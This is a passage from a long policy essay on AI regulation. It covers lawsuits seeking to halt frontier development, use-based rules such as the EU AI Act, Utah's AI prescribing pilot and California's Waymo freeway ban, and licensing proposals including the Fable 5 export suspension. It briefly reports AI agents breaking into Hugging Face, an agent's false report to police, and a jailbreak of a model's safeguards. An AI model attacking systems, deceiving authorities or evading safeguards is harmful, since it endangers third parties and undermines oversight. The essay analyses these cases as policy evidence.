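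The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order companies to stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they challenge are building AI that improves itself, building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. As evidence, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack, later incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, and warnings from the companies' own leaders.

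The order they want comes close to a halt for these companies. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing. It would also forbid letting AI systems run research into more capable ones. Existing models could stay in use, so the order would avoid much of the conflict with current users that the Sanders bill risks.

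In principle, a lawsuit could produce a halt that no legislature would pass, because a judge does not need the support of a majority of voters. As of 13 November, no defendant in this lawsuit had responded and no court had ruled on it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were doubtful about suing to stop AI before a disaster happens. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, and legislators could change the law it relied on.

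Some state governments are asking for similar orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which has a Republican attorney general, asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Resistance to AI development is therefore no longer confined to activists or to one party, as it might have seemed when Koonin wrote his paper.

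### Lobbying, investment and dependence

Restraint has also met some resistance. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The suit was filed after company leaders called for a slower pace. This is close to what Koonin predicts, because the alleged victims are customers who would miss out on better models. However, it is only one case, not a mass movement of oncologists and farmers.

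The AI industry is much better organised than its customers. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions through its network on the midterm elections. Ruddock finds that the industry gained little from this. In Ohio, where an affiliate of the fund spent heavily, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and many voters cared more about the cost of living. Even when its candidates lose, the industry can still lobby over definitions, thresholds and exemptions after most voters have stopped paying attention.

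Investment may be a bigger obstacle, because it increases the number of people who would lose money immediately. In mid-November Anthropic set terms for a share offering worth up to $64.35 billion, according to EconoTimes. Much of the value of such shares depends on models the company has not built yet, so a halt would hurt shareholders even if every current product stayed on the market. If pension funds buy the shares, some of those losses would fall on people who do not think of themselves as AI investors.

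The more hospitals and businesses rely on existing AI models, the harder it becomes to withdraw them, which is a reason to limit a halt to new training. Dependence on existing models does not by itself give users a reason to oppose such a halt, and it might even make them more cautious about a new model that could disrupt systems they rely on.

Koonin doubts that a halt would last for years, and public opinion in one autumn cannot settle the question. The limits on nuclear power show that governments can sustain an expensive restriction, at least where coal or gas can supply the energy instead. Existing AI models would partly substitute for future ones, but less well if other countries kept advancing. Support for a halt may also depend on recent accidents. If a halt prevented new ones, memories of the July attack would fade while the forgone benefits grew, so opposition would probably be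 stronger after several quiet years than at the start.

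## Regulating uses of AI instead of its development

Rules on the use of AI don't require anyone to stop building it, so they can work even if its development cannot be halted. A law names an activity, such as choosing whom to hire, and gives duties to the company that sells an AI system for that activity (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). A regulator with power over the activity enforces those duties through fines, recalls or the loss of a permit.

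Koonin points out that bank supervision works because banks cannot escape it, since they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that dislikes its supervisors could move abroad or publish its weights. He means this as a warning about supervising developers, but it also explains why regulating use is easier. A hospital cannot take its patients abroad, a carmaker needs public roads, and a supermarket has to hire people who live nearby, so their regulators have the same power over them wherever the model was developed.

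A government's power to regulate uses of AI is weaker when they take place online. Someone with a rash can describe it to a foreign chatbot that no medical board has licensed. A government can fine the company behind the chatbot only if the company has staff, assets or paying customers in the country. It can also block the website, but determined users will get around the block.

### Four tiers in one personnel department

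The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known law of this kind. According to the law firm Cooley, it applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market. The Act sorts systems into four tiers, mostly by use, so a single personnel department could easily have systems in all four.

| Tier | Example | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
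| Prohibited | Software that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Nobody may sell or use it, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Provider and deployer must meet a long list of duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
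| Minimal | A spam filter | No special duties | – |

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, adding prohibitions on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk tier includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

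### A hiring program under the Act

Suppose a company in Texas uses Moonshot's K3 to build a program that ranks job applicants, and a German supermarket chain uses the program for 40,000 applications a year. The Texan company is the provider. Before selling the program in the EU, it must work out how the program could harm applicants, for example by marking down women who have taken maternity leave, and reduce those risks. It must also check its data for bias, which can require information about ethnicity or health that privacy law normally protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments extended the legal basis for some of these checks.

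The program must also keep logs and let a person understand and override its rankings. The provider must write technical documentation and instructions, check its own compliance (the Act requires no outside assessor for hiring software) and register the program in an EU database. After the sale, the provider must monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents.

The supermarket chain is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the program. It must also give a trained person the authority to overrule the program. A rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain what part the program played. Either company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

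Human oversight may be the hardest of these duties to carry out well. Reading 40,000 applications for five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people, and the chain bought the program to avoid that work. At 30 seconds each, one person could finish in about 330 hours but would probably approve nearly everything. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend.

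None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also moved the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split these changes from a larger package and rushed them through so that they would take effect before the old deadline, and they did so with six days left. The law firm Cobalt says the EU postponed the duties because the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines that companies need were unfinished.

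According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments also clarified the scope of a grace period for programs already on the market when the duties begin. Under the Act, these programs are mostly exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, so the Texan company has a good reason to sell its program before December 2027. Until then, European privacy and equality law still protects applicants, but the delay shows that even regulation everyone considers feasible can take many years.

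### American agencies and a Korean law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its agencies mostly apply older laws to whatever tools a company uses. If an Ohio supermarket bought the same hiring program, no federal rule would require anyone to register it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 would still forbid the supermarket to discriminate, and a rejected applicant could complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or sue. In medicine, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale and has authorised more than 1,000 that contain AI.

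Protection therefore depends on which agency covers an activity and how willing it is to enforce the law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group, which is the kind of discrimination a ranking program is most likely to produce. Applicants can still sue, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed older applicants to bring a joint case against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. States have tried to fill the gaps. Koonin counts about 370 AI-related measures in state legislatures in 2026, but the Trump administration wants to override state AI rules.

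South Korea chose a general law closer to the European one. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places extra duties on companies whose AI is "high-impact", which includes AI for hiring, loans and medical devices. These companies must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight, and their duties began almost two years before the European ones. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, which gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. But the Korean law has no category of banned uses, and its highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the European maximum. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

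### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators can also gradually allow AI into the activities they oversee. Utah normally allows only licensed people to prescribe medicines. Its Office of AI Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it may grant two extensions and can end an agreement at any time.

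On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review:

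- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would put the second change nearer the 600th.)

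A hundred patients are enough to identify a poor system. A system whose prescriptions physicians would agree with only 90 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. The test is also fairly demanding. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in earlier tests, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96 per cent would still fail about one time in five.

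The pilot is much worse at finding rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no case among the first 100 patients, but less than 1 per cent among the first 500. If it harmed one in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no case among the first 500. That is probably acceptable for acne cream, which rarely does lasting damage, but would not be for heart medicine. Utah has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs in an earlier pilot, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions.

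The monthly sample in the last stage would miss most individual mistakes. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong in a way that patients don't notice. A random tenth of the prescriptions has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. Over three months the chance rises to 79 per cent, so physicians would probably discover a persistent fault eventually, but by then most of the affected patients would have used the wrong cream.

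The consumer group Public Citizen criticised this kind of design before Nolla's pilot began, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The state's agreement with Doctronic now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before review loosens, instead of 250 in total. This is an improvement, because a system could do well on common drugs and badly on the rest.

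Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device under federal law, in which case it might need the FDA's permission. Utah's office says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact.

Utah's conditions would work just as well if Nolla's system ran on K3, because the state controls who may prescribe.

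### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV could act within six days of the first incident because Waymo needs its permits. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover both the permit for commercial service and the one for driverless testing.

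*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" to construction workers. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing. The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, but its cars can still drive on city streets. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

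Waymo says its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, moving passengers back into ordinary cars could cause more injuries than the ban prevents. However, the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so the cars could still have a serious weakness in one situation. The DMV restricted only the roads where it had evidence of such a weakness, which seems reasonable.

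The ban also came after an earlier attempt to solve the problem. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and told federal regulators in June that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. After it resumed the rides later in the year, three more cars entered closed work zones. Regulators can learn this way when each failure is small and visible and they can take the cars off the road, but not if the first serious failure is irreversible, as people who want a halt fear.

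California stopped one use of Waymo's technology, but the company is still developing it, testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### The case for regulating only uses

Some people think governments should regulate uses of AI and leave its development alone. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued this in 2024 when he opposed a California bill on advanced models. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and says it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor. IBM similarly advised the US Senate in 2023 to regulate specific uses instead of the technology itself.

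The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse belong mainly where the harm happens, for example in email filters. They use the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. The text of a phishing email can be identical to that of an honest one, and the harm comes from the link or the sender. A model that receives only a request to write a polite email doesn't have the information to distinguish the two.

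The cases from Utah and California support part of this view. Physicians know which acne patients need a human doctor, and a motor vehicle department knows why construction zones are dangerous. A regulator testing a general-purpose model would have to anticipate both problems, along with thousands of others. Rules on use also leave researchers free to experiment.

IBM and other model developers have an interest in this position because it moves much of the legal burden to their customers. Koonin doesn't go as far as Ng, since he also wants safety records from frontier developers.

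### Uses that nobody declared

Ng's comparison is weaker for models that people can put to a new use without building a new product. A supermarket manager could paste 50 applications into K3 and ask for the best five. Moonshot didn't sell K3 for hiring, and the manager may never have heard of the AI Act. Under the Act, someone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. In practice, though, a store manager can't test a model for bias or write its technical documentation, and a regulator would be unlikely to find out that the manager had used it for hiring.

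AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also be hard to regulate by use because one task may fall under several regulators. An agent that manages a patient's affairs might renew a prescription, pay for it and book a driverless car to collect it. Medical, financial and transport regulators would each cover one step, and they might all miss a fault in how the agent combines the steps. Each regulator could still enforce its own rules, and general laws can cover some of what those rules miss. Utah's consumer protection law, for instance, applies whether or not a business uses AI.

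Criminals are harder to deter by regulating uses, because someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers is already breaking the law and won't be put off by another rule. Supporters of regulating only uses reply that criminals would also evade rules on models by downloading an open-weight one, which is true once such a model exists. A rule on developers might prevent the release of a dangerous model, but only in countries that enforce it, so much of the protection has to come from better defences.

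### Harm before any sale

Ng's and IBM's approach helps least when the harm comes from inside the developer. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. No hospital or employer had deployed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, so no sector regulator was responsible for their conduct. Laws against computer crime do apply to such an attack, and California has sued OpenAI over it, but legal action of this kind comes only after the attack has happened.

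The use of AI that worries Amodei most, building its own successors, is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses either. Legislators could add it, since AI research is an activity like any other, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be a rule of this kind. But such a rule would restrict development, so regulators would face the problems of verification and international competition that use-based regulation is supposed to avoid.

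### Why the EU added duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, dealt almost entirely with uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating, and companies soon began building many kinds of products on similar models. A company that sells a hiring program built on such a model often knows little about the model's training data, and its customers know even less. A law that placed duties only on the company and its customers would require information that only the model's developer had.

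The EU therefore also gave duties to the developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must give technical information to the companies that build on their models, which makes the rules on use workable for the Texan company and its customers. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. This duty covers dangers that can't be assigned to any one use, such as a model that helps many people carry out cyberattacks.

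## Licensing and approval before release

The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks, but they don't need permission to release a model. A licensing law makes release illegal until a public authority permits it, so a model stays off the market if the authority is unsure or slow.

Such a law must define what it covers, usually by computation, company size or capability. A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could later raise that threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Raising it would exempt ordinary models but would not catch a dangerous model trained efficiently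 enough to fall below it.

A trigger based on a model's capabilities is closer to the danger. In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia announced a bill on testing advanced models before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The drawback is that someone has to test a model's capabilities before knowing whether the law requires testing.

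The applicant submits its own test results, a description of its safeguards and evidence that thieves could not easily copy the weights. Government staff or approved private evaluators then repeat some of the tests. The authority can approve the model, approve it with conditions, such as release to selected customers only, or refuse. After a refusal, the developer can add safeguards and reapply, challenge the decision in court or give up.

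### Training, releasing and operating

Requiring a licence to release a model allows the finished model to be tested first. But it comes too late to prevent harm that starts at the developer before release, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

A training licence is granted before the run begins, so examiners can judge only the developer's plans. They could ask how the developer will protect the weights, when it will pause for tests and which results would make it abandon the run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses this kind of approval for medium-sized runs. A training licence can prevent dangers from internal use, but examiners have to guess what the model will be able to do. It also restricts development itself, so it faces the problems of verification and foreign competition that a release licence partly avoids.

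An authority can also license the company, as regulators do with banks. It would check the company's security, management and finances, and could withdraw the licence for bad conduct. It would not have to approve every model, which suits a company that updates its models every few weeks, but it would learn less about each one.

### Why companies obey aviation, drug and bank regulators

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. An airline can't hide its planes, and it couldn't insure unapproved ones or land them abroad. The FAA can also ground a design it has already approved, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. The ban lasted 20 months. Boeing's own employees had done part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, which is a warning about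 letting AI developers test themselves.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar power over medicines because it controls their sale. Pharmacies can't legally stock most unapproved drugs and insurers seldom pay for them, so a foreign manufacturer that wants to sell to American patients has to run the same trials as an American one. Koonin points out that the FDA approves discrete products with a known chemical composition. A pill stays the same after approval, but users can connect an AI model to new tools or, if they have the weights, retrain it, so the test results may soon no longer apply.

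Banks depend on the state for charters and deposit insurance. AI developers don't, but they need chips, electricity and customers, so a government could create a similar dependence by forbidding cloud companies to rent large clusters to unlicensed developers, or by forbidding businesses to buy from those developers.

### From Altman's agency to Amodei's tests

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for a licensing body. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on testing and reporting rather than licences, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. At the state level, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that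 the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law.

By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing weaker rules than Altman had asked for in 2023. Its blueprint for a federal law would require developers to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to test models on time. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released six models a year and one team needed 45 days per model, CAISI would need about four teams working continuously.

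Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It had supported disclosure laws on the grounds that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably miss the worst ones. On 10 June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that this phase was over, mainly because his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a model could do to computer security. He wanted rules modelled on the FAA's:

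- Every model above a compute threshold would undergo testing by a qualified third party, which could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks in those areas, but not for other reasons.
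- Developers would have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents.

He expected that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful models came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The accompanying Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spends $900 million a year on this work and earns little would be exempt, however dangerous its model. The exemption protects small companies, but they too can publish model weights, which nobody can then recall.

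The framework is also more cautious than the essay about the power to block. It presents that power as a set of options and suggests that legislators could start with a lighter version. Under the main option, an agency could act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Unlike under a strict licence, a developer that had completed its evaluations could release a model without waiting for the agency's approval.

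Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The proposal could also hurt Anthropic, as the company learned two days later.

### A hundred models and an imperfect test

The usefulness of any such test depends on its accuracy and on how many models are dangerous. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and passes 90 per cent of safe ones. These invented figures give the following results on average.

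| | Approved | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Safe models | 88.2 | 9.8 | 98 |

Only 14 per cent of the models the test stops are dangerous, so most developers who complain about a refusal will be right that their model is not dangerous. But the test also cuts the share of released models that are dangerous from 2 per cent to less than half a per cent.

If releasing a dangerous model does harm H and stopping a safe one costs D, the test prevents 1.6 × H of harm and costs 9.8 × D, so it is worthwhile if H is more than about six times D. If stopping a safe model costs society $200 million in lost benefits, the wrong refusals cost $1.96 billion. The test is then not worth having if a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, because it prevents only $1.6 billion of harm. It is worth having if a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, because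 it prevents $16 billion.

Testing also delays the safe models that pass. If the delay costs $50 million for each of the 98 safe models, it adds $4.9 billion, and H has to exceed about $4.3 billion for the test to be worthwhile. When a test is slow, delaying the models it approves can cost more than wrongly refusing others.

The same test becomes more useful as the share of dangerous models rises. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, it would stop 16 of them and only 8 safe ones. Leaving aside any harm from delay, the test would then be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than half as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe model. This supports Amodei's view that a rule can be premature in 2023 and sensible three years later.

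Averages are a poor guide if a single failure could be irreversible. If a test has an 80 per cent chance of catching each of two dangerous models, the chance that at least one gets through is 36 per cent. Someone who fears that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would find that risk far too high, and would want a limit on training instead of a test before release.

Developers could also weaken the test by choosing who carries it out. If a dangerous model had a 20 per cent chance of passing with any one evaluator, a developer that could try three and submit the best result would have a 49 per cent chance of getting it passed, assuming the evaluators make independent mistakes. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

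Real tests may also be worse than the invented one. Koonin doubts that formal safety tests can work at all, because the risks are so broad, people use models in so many ways and the technology changes so fast. Khan adds that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or the progress of AI that improves itself, two of the main dangers OpenAI's blueprint is meant to address. Evaluators can at least test for hacking by giving a model practice targets and seeing whether it breaks in. A licence based on today's tests would therefore be more useful against misuse than against a model that pursues its own goals.

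### The June order and the suspension of Fable 5

In 2026 the US government rejected licences in principle but used one in practice. On 2 June President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualified.

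An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Some of his officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text rejects that idea, and nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

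That clause limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received a letter from the government ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor software flaws that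 were already known.

The legal basis was export control, under which giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the department told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". According to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026), Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, but announced that the system would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

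The suspension was licensing in the legal sense. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to provide two models to foreigners, and it had no practical way to provide them only to Americans. If the fallback to Opus 4.8 was a condition of lifting the suspension, the government also gave Fable 5 conditional approval.

The restriction lacked most of what makes a licensing system predictable, though. Anthropic had no published standard to meet before the launch, and the restriction applied to only one developer, although Anthropic said rival models could find the same flaws. The company had also spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government beforehand, but this did not prevent the restriction. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would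 "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The episode also makes the voluntary 30-day review harder to decline, because developers now know that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within hours. In August, five Democratic senators demanded an explanation of what *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) called unpredictable oversight of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

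The FRONTIER Act would set clearer rules for such interventions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. Under this bill, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 for 18 days, but it would have had to state its reasons.

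### The bill blocked on 29 September

By mid-September, senators from both parties were working on a stronger law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block releases, and overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the negotiations had stalled.

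The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Under the bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would write enforceable technical standards and security rules. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The compulsory review and waiting period would be close to a licence, but developers wouldn't necessarily need the board's approval.

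Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The defeat therefore shows very little about how a normal vote would have gone. In an article published that day, Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory national security testing of new models.

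Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He also wanted federal rules to deal with the growing number of different state laws. He complained that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". One of Anthropic's options would meet that complaint, since the agency would have to sue the developer and persuade a court before it could block a model.

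Khan warns that Congress could cancel state AI laws at once, while a federal testing system would take years to build. Until it was ready, developers would face weaker rules than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests worked.

### Relocation, open weights and incumbents

Koonin's objection that developers could move abroad is weaker if a licence depends on where a company sells its models rather than where it trains them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would apply to any entity in US interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a large enough model. A company that moved to Singapore would escape the rules only by giving up its American customers, and it would also have to move its staff and find chips abroad.

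Control over market access gives the United States or the EU strong leverage, because a frontier developer has to earn back billions of dollars. A small country has much less leverage, since the developer could stay out of its market. This leverage also fails against a developer that doesn't depend on sales in the country, such as a foreign military project, and against a company that gives away its model weights.

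Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compares open-weight models to pirate radio. The FCC once traced an illegal station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. If anything, the comparison is too favourable to licensing, because investigators can follow a pirate station's signal, but someone running an open-weight model such as K3 on private machines sends out none. A government can inspect banks, hospitals and cloud companies, so it could still stop them from using an unlicensed model, but licensing would have little effect on criminals.

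The case for approval before release is stronger when a domestic developer plans to publish a model's weights, because a regulator that later discovers a danger cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A law could therefore require only a light review before developers offer a model through their own servers, but much stronger evidence of safety before they publish its weights. However, American users who want open weights might then turn to Chinese models.

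The Brookings article's main objection is that licences enrich the companies that hold them. Broadcasters received their frequencies in return for promises about fairness and diversity, then gradually persuaded the government to drop many of those conditions. But radio frequencies are scarce, so giving one to a station excludes another, whereas an AI authority could approve every model that passed. The article itself praises another form of approval before sale, the FCC's certification of electronic devices. It requires even talking toys to meet a technical standard, and it has not given a few toymakers a monopoly.

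Fixed costs remain a problem for smaller developers. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would take 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion one. Khan describes such requirements as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. The government could pay for the tests, which would also make the evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge.

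An authority that can refuse to approve a model's release could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Anthropic's framework lists several possible safeguards against this, including equal treatment of equally capable models and a quick appeal to a court. Such protections could slow decisions, but without them developers would have good reason to fear the authority.

### If developers abroad continue

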